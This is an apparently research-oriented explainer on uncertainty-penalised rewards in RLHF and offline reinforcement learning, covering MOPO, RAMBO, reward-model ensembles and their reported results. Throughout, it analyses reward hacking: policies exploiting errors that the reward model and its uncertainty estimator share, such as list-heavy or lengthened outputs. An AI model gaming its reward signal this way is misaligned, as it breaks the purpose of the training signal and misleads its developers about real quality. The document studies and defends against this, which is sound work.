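# Protecting uncertainty estimates from the policies trained against them: adversarial training, relabelling and held-out evaluation

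## How uncertainty penalties work and how a policy gets around them

An uncertainty penalty is an amount that engineers subtract from a machine-learned reward where that reward looks unreliable. Engineers use it in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and shifts towards the actions that earned high rewards. The system being trained is called the policy. In a robot it turns sensor readings into movements, and in a language model it turns a prompt into a response. In a game, the rules determine the reward, but nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer helpful, so engineers train a second model to produce the score. In robotics they often train a model of the environment too, so that the policy can practise without damaging anything.

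Learned models have errors, and a policy in training drifts towards the errors that increase its reward. An uncertainty penalty reduces this gain by lowering the reward where the models are estimated to be unreliable. But that estimate also comes from learned models, so it has errors too, and the policy learns to exploit them.

### Learning a reward from preferences

Most of the language-model work uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ with probability σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin flip, a one-point gap means about 73%, and a three-point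 gap about 95%. Fitting means choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. (Only gaps enter the formula, so the absolute level of the scores stays open. That matters as soon as someone compares scores across several models.)

The fitted score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for human judgement. Experimenters optimise it in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and returns the top one, without changing the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy in many small steps, each of which makes high-scoring responses a little more likely.

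Optimisation pressure is how strongly either method has optimised against the reward model. Researchers usually measure it in nats by KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, where π is the current policy and π₀ is the one that training started from. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 8.4 nats for 12,500, so the number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence. In PPO, engineers often subtract a multiple of the log ratio from the reward. This KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from π₀ but carries no information about where the reward model is wrong.

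When training optimises a policy hard enough against a proxy reward, the reward keeps rising while real quality rises for a while, flattens and then falls. This is called overoptimisation. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality. Human judgements are expensive, so experimenters usually treat a larger reward model's score as the truth and call it the gold reward, though that score is imperfect too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, attributes the problem to engineers first estimating the objective from data and then optimising it adaptively. The estimate may fit the recorded preferences well, but those preferences cover only the responses that people compared, and optimisation produces different ones.

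### Subtracting the doubt

The penalised reward is

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

Here u is an uncertainty estimator, a function that gives a large value where the learned model is likely to be wrong, and λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of uncertainty. The most common source of u is an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same job with different random seeds. The members should agree where the training data determine the answer, but their scores differ where the data don't, so the spread of the scores serves as u.

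*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) applies the same formula, r − λu, to language models. It replaces the ensemble with a single reward model that outputs a distribution over scores, and computes u by comparing each new response's distribution with the most recent ones stored during training. In principle, if the policy drifts slowly, the baseline for u therefore drifts with it.

One can also take the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtract the variance instead of the standard deviation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives all of these from a single problem, in which an adversary can replace the believed distribution of a response's reward with a more pessimistic one but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from the original. The adversary's best choice gives an effective reward of −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where the expectation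 is over the original distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. This approaches the mean as β goes to infinity and the ensemble's minimum as β goes to zero. If the original distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

So the penalised reward can be justified as the worst case over beliefs near one's own, but any errors in those beliefs carry over to it. If the ensemble's variance doesn't track the real error, as Hahami and colleagues point out, the derivation is still valid but the penalty does nothing useful.

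### The lower bound in MOPO

The best-known argument for the penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset without further access to the environment. One approach fits a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and trains the policy inside it. The model's predictions go wrong far from the data. In online training, the policy would act on these errors, fail, and so generate data that corrects the model, but offline training collects no new data. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) subtracted a penalty for uncertain predictions from the reward and proved that, under a condition, the penalised total reward is an underestimate of the real total.

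The proof is short. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns in the real environment, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ just below 1, and let Ĵ(π) be the total it earns inside the learned model. For a state s and action a, let G(s, a) be the value of the next state that the model predicts minus the value of the next state that reality would produce. "Value" here means what π would go on to earn in reality from that state. These gaps add up exactly to the error in the total:

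Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · Σ G(s, a)

The sum is a discounted expectation over the states and actions that π visits inside the learned model. Rearranging gives J(π) ≥ Σ (r − γ|G|). Nobody can compute G, since it depends on real values, but it is never larger than c · d(s, a), where d is the distance between the predicted and the real distribution over next states, and c is a cap on how large a value can be. If no single reward exceeds r_max in size, c = r_max/(1 − γ). Now suppose that u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a u an admissible error estimator. Setting λ = γc,

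J(π) ≥ Σ (r(s, a) − λu(s, a))

Everything on the right-hand side is known, and a policy that scores well on it does at least that well in reality. A related bound holds for the policy π̂ that maximises the penalised total: J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π) for every other policy π, where ε(π) is the uncertainty that π accumulates along its path. π̂ should therefore do about as well as the behaviour that produced the dataset, because that behaviour accumulates little uncertainty.

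The inequality requires the estimator u to be at least as large as the model's error everywhere along the path of the policy in question. An estimator that is right on average, or even on 99% of inputs, is not enough if training carries the policy to inputs where it is wrong. Nobody knows the policy's path in advance, because it results from optimising the penalised reward, which depends on u. Checking u on held-out data from the original dataset covers only the paths in that dataset, which may differ from the policy's.

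Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimator of u "lacks theoretical guarantees". They fit an ensemble of dynamics models, each of which predicts a bell curve for the next state, and use the width of the widest curve as u. They leave λ for the user to tune, and note that it should be larger if u underestimates the true error. (With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theoretical value of λ is 99, which would be a severe penalty.) The penalised method still beat the same method without a penalty on eleven of twelve standard simulated-robot datasets. The exception was a dataset of good and mediocre hopping, where the penalty cut the score from 56.0 to 23.7. On a task where a simulated cheetah had to jump, using data from one that had only learned to run, the penalised method averaged 4,017 points, against 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best episode in the data.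 These results show that the estimator was good enough for those policies at that amount of training, but they don't test whether the theorem's condition holds.

The same argument applies to a reward model. Let r* be the true value of a response. If λu ≥ r − r*, then r* ≥ r − λu, so the penalised reward is a lower bound on the true value. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states this requirement as an assumption that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. Most papers that penalise rewards need a similar assumption, whether or not they state it.

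### Why optimisation breaks the condition

Split the learned score into truth and error, r = r* + e. The penalised reward is then

r − λu = r* + (e − λu)

A policy can increase the penalised reward by finding better responses or by finding responses where e − λu is large, meaning that the score is too high and the estimator gives little uncertainty. Without the penalty, the second method required only a large e. The penalty stops that method from working where uncertainty is high, but the policy can still use it where uncertainty is low. Exploiting these low-uncertainty errors to gain penalised reward is second-order exploitation.

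Three responses are enough to see it. Take λ = 1.5.

| Response | Score r | Uncertainty u | True value r* | Penalised, λ = 1.5 | Penalised, λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.75 | −19.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 2.2 | −0.5 |

A is an honest, decent answer. B is a bad answer with an inflated score, the highest of the three before the penalty. The ensemble members disagree about B, which is the kind of error the penalty is meant to catch, and the penalty lowers its score to 0.75, just below A's. C is also bad, and its score is inflated by 3 points, but the members agree about it, so the penalty takes off only 0.3. That leaves C well ahead at 2.2, and an optimiser that would have settled on B without the penalty now settles on C.

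Raising λ puts C below A only when 2.5 − 0.2λ < 1.0 − 0.1λ, which means λ above 15, ten times the original setting. A penalty that large can also reject good responses. Suppose we add a response D with a score of 2.0, an uncertainty of 0.25 and a true value of 2.0, which makes it the best response. At λ = 1.5, D beats A by 1.625 to 0.85. At λ = 15, D scores −1.75 and loses to A, only because it is slightly more unusual. In practice, nobody would know that λ has to exceed 15, because working that out requires the true value of C.

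(The example also shows that demoting a bad response is easier than bounding its value. B's penalised score of 0.75 is still well above its true value of −1. The MOPO condition fails for B as well as for C; B just happens to land on the right side of A.)

The policy can learn to get around the penalty without representing the estimator or aiming at it. If C-type responses exist and the policy sometimes produces one, training makes that response more likely, and the policy then samples similar responses more often. Searching over more candidates also turns up worse cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds how far the winner's score overstates its quality when a search picks the best of K candidates by an ensemble's average score. Under a condition on the tails of the errors, and apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the expected overstatement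 is at most √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the error in that average. This bound grows slowly with K (squaring K raises it by about 41%), but without limit.

Small ensembles also make u noisy. Hahami and colleagues note that with five members the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, from the formula √(2/(K − 1)), where K is here the number of members. Reducing that to 10% would take 201 members. If the five scores for a response were independent draws from a normal distribution, their measured variance would be less than a tenth of the true variance about 1.8% of the time. Among 12,500 candidates, that would be about 220 responses, each with a penalty far too small for its real uncertainty. The optimiser favours such responses because it selects for high reward after the penalty. The reward models also stay fixed during training, so a chance agreement between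 them is still there the next time the policy produces something similar.

### What happened when researchers tried it

A defence removes exploitation if more optimisation pressure never brings it back, and only delays it if the gold reward still falls later or through a different exploit. No finite experiment can show that exploitation will never return. If the gold reward doesn't fall during an experiment, that is evidence only up to the optimisation pressure tested, and only about failures that the gold reward measures.

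The case for ensembles starts with *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). The policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses, and the team used those labels to train ensembles of five much smaller proxy models, most often with 44 million parameters each. The models in an ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random initialisation of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In one version of the experiment, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. They compared optimising the policy against the mean of the five scores, the minimum (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

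With best-of-n sampling, taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance produced no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, while taking their mean did overoptimise on noisy labels. Final gold reward was about 30% higher with ensembles than with a single reward model on clean labels, and about 75% higher on noisy ones. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

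The best-of-n curves stop at 8.4 nats because going further would have taken too much compute; 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts already took about 700 hours of GPU time. PPO pushes a policy much further, and there the downturn came back, so it had only been delayed. The runs with a KL penalty are harder to classify because the penalty limits the optimization pressure the test requires. They show that an ensemble lets one use a much weaker KL penalty, but they can't show what happens to a policy without that constraint.

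A stronger claim comes from Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model: the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only some small added matrices. Five sets of such matrices make an inexpensive ensemble, but the members come out too much alike. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes the matrices apart. (It stacks them and favours a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values, as a computable substitute for its rank.)

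In their comparison of the two ensembles, the plain and diverse versions performed almost identically on held-out preference data for the summarisation task, with an accuracy of 0.697 for both and calibration errors of 0.480 and 0.481. Under optimisation, however, the plain ensemble's uncertainty rose sharply as the policy moved from 0 to 50 nats, and between 50 and 100 it could barely separate good responses from over-optimised ones. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually across the whole range. A static test would have missed this difference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark that compares uncertainty-aware reward models on common terms, finds that the best method varies from case to case, but it deliberately uses only static tests and leaves out reinforcement learning. Its rankings may well be right and still be a poor guide to which estimators stay reliable when a policy is trained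 against them.

With the diverse ensemble, a policy trained on the mean reward alone overoptimised significantly. When the team subtracted the uncertainty from the mean, the gold reward held up, and they report that overoptimisation was "eliminated". The experiment was on summarisation, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a reward model of about 350 million parameters, a 6-billion-parameter gold model and four random seeds.

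In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more pessimistic. To test how much it matters that ensemble members share a pretrained model, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, which they used to compare "finetune" ensembles, whose members share a pretrained model, with "pretrain" ensembles, whose members do not. They also had to fix the free constant in the Bradley–Terry scores so that a minimum or median across members would be meaningful. The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but in best-of-16 selection, two models with different pretraining chose different winners more than half the time.

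More diverse ensembles performed better. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, a policy that used a single reward model beat the starting policy on 85.3% of prompts, according to an even larger reward model used as the evaluator. A finetune ensemble reached 87.3% and a pretrain ensemble 90%. The conservative rules did little better than the plain mean, and the minimum was generally worse. Under reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score could fall while the training objective rose. This happened often with single models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when the reward models were the smallest size. Scores from a separate language model that had never seen the preference data showed more of this decline than the first evaluator's scores did.

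Eisenstein and colleagues found that after training against the ensemble, a dialogue policy gave about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became short and vague, with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that asserts little is hard to contradict. The ensemble did not prevent any of this because its members all favoured the same features. Their explanation, which fits response C exactly, is that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between better and worse responses, where the data are, but underestimate it far away, where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

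The ensemble in that last analysis used the plain mean, with no penalty for disagreement. Three of its five members went to about 50% lists by themselves, so there may have been disagreement for a penalty to act on. For length and copying, where the whole ensemble moved together, it is hard to see what a penalty could have caught.

### How "eliminated" and "not eliminated" can both be true

The headline findings of Zhai and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues contradict each other less than they seem to, because the two teams were looking for different things. Zhai's team relabelled the summarisation data with the gold model, so the gold reward was exactly what the labels expressed. This setup can't reveal biases that the labels and the gold model share. If human annotators or a gold model mildly favour long summaries, the proxies learn that preference, the policy exaggerates it, and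 a gold model with the same preference still scores the result highly. Eisenstein's team used human preferences, added a judge from outside the preference data, and counted lists and characters directly, so they could detect a change that every reward model scored highly.

The policies were also trained differently. Zhai's policy trained with a KL term alongside the uncertainty penalty, and with ensemble members that had been trained with a special objective to make them differ from one another. Eisenstein's team trained each policy roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, reasoning that a policy partway through training may earn less reward than it could with longer training at the same KL divergence.

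Zhai and colleagues found that a penalty from a diverse ensemble can stop the gold reward from falling, in one task and over the range they tried. In their setup, errors that make members disagree (type B) were enough to cause the fall, and the penalty removed them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the penalty doesn't affect errors that members share (type C). Both findings can hold for the same ensemble, with type B failures removed and type C failures remaining. By the test above, the summarisation result is removal within a range for type B. It doesn't carry over to type C failures, which would not have lowered a gold reward with the same blind spot.

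### Counting independent judges

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten identically configured reward models on the same dataset and found that they gave widely different scores to the same response, a plain factual answer about who created Superman. They then made the KL penalty heavier where the ensemble's scores had high variance, and trained eighty policies with this rule and eighty without. For GPT-2, a small language model, the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy was 29% without the rule and 5% with it. Average quality did not change significantly, but the method is still useful because it made bad outcomes rarer.

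Their theory, however, assumes that reward errors are independent across responses and average to zero. A reward model that favours lists violates both assumptions. In six of their seven setups, the errors meet these assumptions by design, because a language model states a range of scores, the training reward is drawn at random from that range, and the "true" reward is its midpoint. Only the GPT-2 experiment had a separate gold model, so errors shared across responses could have shown up only in that experiment.

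Measuring the errors that members share takes labelled data. The standard summary is an effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language-model judges on a task with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, 5.1% of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, because at that correlation the formula levels off at about 2.6.

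*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ten open-weight judges with an average error correlation of 0.206 amount to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. This matters for ensembles because changing the seed is the easiest way to make one, and Coste and colleagues made theirs this way. The panels consist of judges that choose between answers or label them, so the exact figures may not transfer to reward models under attack from a policy. If anything, optimisation would probably make the problem of shared errors worse, since it searches for items that all the models get wrong together.

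Afrin and Shihab tested reward models in a setting closer to real use and found that an ensemble of four had an effective size of about 1.5. In a second experiment, a small language model wrote 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models picked the winner. Compared with single models, the ensemble clearly reduced the overstatement of the winner's score and picked correct answers slightly more often. The uncertainty penalty added almost nothing. It chose a correct answer on 10.8% of problems, against 10.0% for the plain average, a difference of one problem. Only about 3% of the generator's attempts were correct, so a useful effect could have gone undetected, but the result is hardly evidence for the penalty.

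The algebra of an ensemble shows why disagreement gives the penalty so little information about error. Each member's error is the sum of a part c that all members share and an independent part v that belongs to that member alone. With J members, the variance of the error in the average score is Var(c) + Var(v)/J, while the expected disagreement is Var(v) · (J − 1)/J. Disagreement therefore reflects only the individual errors, which averaging already reduces, and misses the shared error, which averaging leaves unchanged. This is consistent with the findings of researchers who have checked how well disagreement predicts error on language-model rewards and found only a weak link.

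Afrin and Shihab prove that no formula for u can detect an error shared by every member of the ensemble from the scores alone. If h is any quantity that varies from response to response, adding it to the true quality of every response and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged, along with the disagreements between members. If h grows with length, for example, the same scores could mean that long answers really are better or that every reward model overrates them. Distinguishing the two requires a fresh judgement from outside the ensemble or an assumption about what kinds of error are possible.

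## Training the environment model against the policy: RAMBO

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) deals with errors that a whole ensemble shares by assuming that the real environment is one of the many models that roughly fit the recorded data. Its method, Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline reinforcement learning (RAMBO), has no uncertainty estimator. Instead, it trains the policy against whichever of these models is worst for that policy, so the learned model keeps changing during training in the direction that lowers the policy's reward.

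### Practising inside a learned model

An offline dataset is a list of transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Model-free methods train only on these transitions and usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Model-based methods such as MOPO also train the policy on transitions simulated by the dynamics model, which can include actions that are not in the dataset. These simulations, called rollouts, start from a recorded state and last only k steps, usually between 1 and 5, because prediction errors build up with each step.

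An actor-critic algorithm trains the policy, which is the actor, on the rollouts. The critic is a second network, Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q.

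Rigter and colleagues dropped MOPO's penalty because uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable, and made the predicted transitions pessimistic instead. They still train an ensemble of seven networks, keep the five with the lowest error on held-out transitions, and use one of these at random for each rollout. But disagreement between the members doesn't affect the reward, and RAMBO can lower an overly favourable prediction even when all five agree on it (a type C error).

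### The worst model that still fits

Let J(π, T) be the total discounted reward that policy π earns in an environment model T, and let T̂ be the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. The uncertainty set M contains every model whose predictions stay close to those of T̂ on the recorded states and actions:

M = { T : average over the dataset of TV(T̂(·|s, a), T(·|s, a))² ≤ ξ }

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any event. It runs from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how much of it the set tolerates. The policy is the solution of a maximin problem:

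π̂ = the π that maximises [ the minimum of J(π, T) over all T in M ]

Uehara and Sun (2021) posed this problem in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* and proved a guarantee for its solution. RAMBO attempts to solve it with neural networks, which they left as an open problem.

The definition of M averages only over the dataset. A model can therefore predict anything for an action missing from the dataset and still belong to M, so the worst model in M will predict a bad outcome for that action.

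### Lowering the policy's value

Nobody knows how to search M directly for its worst member. Rigter and colleagues instead lower J step by step, by gradient descent on the model's weights φ. They prove that the gradient is

∇J = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) · ∇ log T_φ(s′, r | s, a) ]

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model and the outcomes that the model generates there. V(s′) is the critic's value for the next state. The bracket is positive when an outcome is better than the critic's estimate and negative when it is worse, so descending this gradient makes the better outcomes less likely and the worse ones more likely. This is the standard policy gradient with the model in place of the policy and the objective reversed. Here (s, a) acts as the state and (s′, r) as the action. Earlier work on robust reinforcement learning trained a separate adversary,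 for instance one that pushed a simulated robot off balance. RAMBO does not need this extra network because the model itself is the adversary.

On its own, this gradient would produce a model that predicts disaster everywhere. Staying inside M should prevent that, but Rigter and colleagues enforce the constraint only loosely. They turn it into an extra term in the objective, fix the weight of that term by hand, and replace the distance from T̂ with the ordinary data-fitting loss. The result is

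loss(φ) = λ · J(π, T_φ) − average over the dataset of log T_φ(s′, r | s, a)

Here λ is the weight of the adversarial term, whereas in MOPO it is the size of a penalty. In the benchmark runs, λ was 0.0003 or zero. The radius ξ no longer appears. A larger λ lets the model move further from the data, but no step of the algorithm checks whether the model is still in M.

Training begins by fitting the model to the data alone. It then repeats three steps 2,000 times:

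1. The current policy generates rollouts in the current model, starting from recorded states.
2. The actor-critic algorithm makes 1,000 updates, each on a batch that is half recorded and half generated.
3. The model's weights take 1,000 steps that reduce the loss above, using the critic's current values.

The critic's values determine which actions the policy makes more likely and which outcomes the model makes less likely, so an error in the critic misdirects the training of both.

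### Why the pessimism collects where data are missing

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the next state is a single number, that the model predicts it with mean m and fixed width σ, and that the recorded average is μ. Suppose also that each extra unit of the next state is worth g to the policy. Let w be the share of the dataset near this state and action, and v how often the policy goes there. If the model could adjust m for this pair alone, the relevant part of the loss would be

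w(m − μ)²/(2σ²) + λvgm

which is smallest at

m = μ − λgσ² · (v/w)

The prediction moves down in proportion to v/w. Where the policy goes about as often as the data do, a λ of 0.0003 barely changes anything. Where the policy goes a thousand times more often than the data, the shift is a thousand times larger, and where there are no data nothing limits it. So the pessimism grows as the policy relies more on a poorly covered region, which a fixed uncertainty estimator can't do. (Real networks can't adjust each prediction separately, so some pessimism may leak into well-covered regions, and a good fit to nearby data may hold up predictions that ought to fall.)

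Rigter and colleagues show the same pattern in a task with one-dimensional states and actions, where the reward equals the state. Actions could range from −1 to 1, but the dataset contained only those between −0.3 and 0.3. The best-fitting model predicted a very high state for an action near 1, and a policy trained on it in the ordinary way chose that action. After 15 rounds of RAMBO, with λ at 0.03, the model still matched the data but predicted low states for actions outside it. The policy settled near 0.3, the best action in the data.

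The pessimism takes time to build up. In another small task, the critic still overvalued unrecorded actions after 5 rounds but had stopped doing so by round 50. Rigter and colleagues see an advantage in this delay, because COMBO, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions from the start, created local peaks in the critic where the policy got stuck. COMBO averaged 1.41 over 20 runs, against 1.49 for RAMBO. But the delay also means that the policy learns from a still uncorrected model early in training.

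### Results on simulated robots

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They scored each trained policy in the simulator, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The gold reward is the real objective, not another learned model, so this is a cleaner test than most of those on language models.

Twelve of the datasets come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and cover three robots (a cheetah, a hopper and a walker) at four levels of quality. "Random" data come from a random policy, "medium" data from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from everything gathered while training that policy, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour. In the other six datasets, called AntMaze, a robot must find its way through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal.

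| Method | MuJoCo total | AntMaze total |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO, best of three settings per dataset | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen offline | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| RAMBO without adversarial updates | 694.4 | 45.8 |
| COMBO (model-based) | 769.7 | 137.6 |
| MOPO (model-based, uncertainty penalty) | 413.4 | 0.0 |
| CQL (model-free) | 767.4 | 303.6 |
| IQL (model-free) | 692.6 (nine datasets) | 378.0 |

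RAMBO has the highest MuJoCo total, but its lead over MOPO is weak evidence that adversarial training helps. MOPO's total of 413.4 comes from another team's rerun, in which it scored about zero on two of the walker datasets. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists much better results for MOPO on the same twelve datasets, with totals of 844.0 for MOPO, 812.4 for RAMBO and 959.5 for MOBILE, a later method that also uses an uncertainty penalty. On this benchmark, then, a well-tuned penalty does at least as well as an adversarial model.

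The comparison with RAMBO's own non-adversarial version is more informative, but it also makes the method look better than it is. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings in the simulator and reported the best. The setting with λ = 0, which turns off the adversarial updates, scored best on four of the twelve MuJoCo datasets and three of the six mazes. A stricter comparison fixes the rollout length at five steps and uses the same λ throughout. The totals are then 740.1 with adversarial updates and 684.2 without them, a gap of 56 points, compared with 132 in the headline figures.

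Nearly all of the benefit came from the hopper. Its score rose from 47.5 to 92.8 on medium data and from 36.7 to 93.5 on medium-replay data. On the walker, the adversarial updates lowered the average score on all four datasets. Each setting had five runs and scores varied widely between them, so no single difference is very reliable, but the results don't support using the adversarial updates by default.

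On medium-expert data, most of the rival methods beat RAMBO. It scored 83.3 with the hopper and 68.3 with the walker, while CQL scored 106.8 and 109.4. Rigter and colleagues argue that RAMBO is unnecessary for such data because simply imitating the best tenth of the recorded episodes works well. They suggest that model-based policies are too aggressive in the mazes and run into walls.

An engineer who can't test policies in the real environment can't pick the best of three settings. Rigter and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that uses only offline information. They picked the setting with the lowest sum of the critic's average value and the variance of that average over the last 100 rounds. With this rule and five new runs per dataset, the MuJoCo total fell from 826.2 to 785.5 and the AntMaze total from 67.0 to 37.8.

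All of these scores come from the end of training runs of the same fixed length. They show that adversarial updates can limit exploitation for that long, but exploitation might return with more training.

### What the guarantee requires

Write L(π) for the worst-case value, the minimum of J(π, T) over M, and T* for the real environment. If T* is in M, then L(π) can't exceed J(π, T*), so the worst-case value is a lower bound on the real one for every policy. Now compare the solution π̂ with any other policy π:

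J(π, T*) − J(π̂, T*) ≤ J(π, T*) − L(π)

This follows because π̂ has the highest worst-case value, so L(π) ≤ L(π̂) ≤ J(π̂, T*). The policy π̂ therefore falls short of the comparison policy π by at most the difference between π's true value and its worst-case value. The bound does not depend on how well the data cover π̂, which nobody could know in advance.

Uehara and Sun then bound the right-hand side, with high probability, by a constant times

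(1 − γ)⁻² · √( C · log(|𝓕|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of transitions, |𝓕| the number of candidate models, δ the allowed probability of failure, and C a measure of coverage. To get C, take a candidate model's average squared error along the path of π, divide it by the same model's error on the data, and take the largest such ratio over all candidates. C is never larger than the greatest ratio between how often π visits a state and action and how often the data contain it, the same kind of ratio as v/w above.

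The true environment, T*, must lie in the set M. Uehara and Sun assume that T* is among the candidate models, and they choose ξ in proportion to log(|𝓕|/δ)/n so that T* stays in M with high probability. Rigter and colleagues chose λ by trial, since too large a value made training unstable and too small a value had no effect. Their networks predict a Gaussian distribution for each next state. If no such network can match the real environment, the model will have errors even on recorded actions. The adversarial updates can do little to correct these errors, because the data-fitting term limits how far the predictions on those actions can change.

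The data must also cover the comparison policy. Random data cover only poor policies, so the guarantee is weak. Medium-expert data include expert behaviour, so the theory implies that RAMBO should approach the expert given enough data, yet it performed worse than most of its rivals on these datasets. Poor coverage can't explain that, so either another condition failed or the bound is too loose to matter. The bound is certainly loose. With γ = 0.99, a million transitions and C = 1, it is ten times the square root of the logarithm, before multiplying by the unknown constant. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so with a constant of 1 the bound is uninformative once the logarithm reaches 100. For networks with around a hundred thousand weights, the logarithm would be far larger.

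Finally, the algorithm must actually find the worst model, and this requirement brings second-order exploitation back. Suppose that gradient descent stops at a model that is bad for π but not the worst, so that the value it reports is too high by g(π). If training maximises the reported value, the same argument gives

J(π, T*) − J(π̂, T*) ≤ J(π, T*) − L(π) + g(π̂)

The extra term is the shortfall g of the adversarial search for the policy that training chooses. A large g raises the reported value, and training favours policies with a high reported value. The policy therefore drifts towards behaviour whose value the adversarial updates have not lowered enough, just as it drifted towards inputs with too small a penalty.

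Uehara and Sun acknowledge that the maximin problem is hard to compute and propose an alternative for cases where one can state a probability distribution over models. Each round, it draws a new model from that distribution, updated on the data, and improves the policy a little inside that model. The sampled models agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so an error that helps the policy in one round is often gone in the next, whereas a chance agreement in a frozen ensemble persists. However, the method's guarantee holds only on average over the environments in the starting distribution, not in every one of them, and resampling doesn't remove an error that all the sampled models share.

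### Anticipating the model's response

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise how RAMBO searches for the worst case. RAMBO alternates between updating the policy and updating the model, treating the other as fixed during each update. Chen and colleagues point out that this alternation is not guaranteed to converge, and argue that it often makes the policy too conservative because the policy hedges against all possible dynamics.

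Their method, ROMBRL, treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, with weights θ, and the model is the follower. In place of the plain gradient ∇_θ J, the policy follows

∇_θ J − (∇²_φθ 𝓛)ᵀ (∇²_φ 𝓛)⁻¹ ∇_φ J

where 𝓛 is the loss that the model minimises. The second derivatives describe how the model's best response would shift if the policy changed slightly, and ∇_φ J describes how much that shift would affect the policy's reward. A change that looks profitable against today's model gets less weight if the model's response would cancel the profit.

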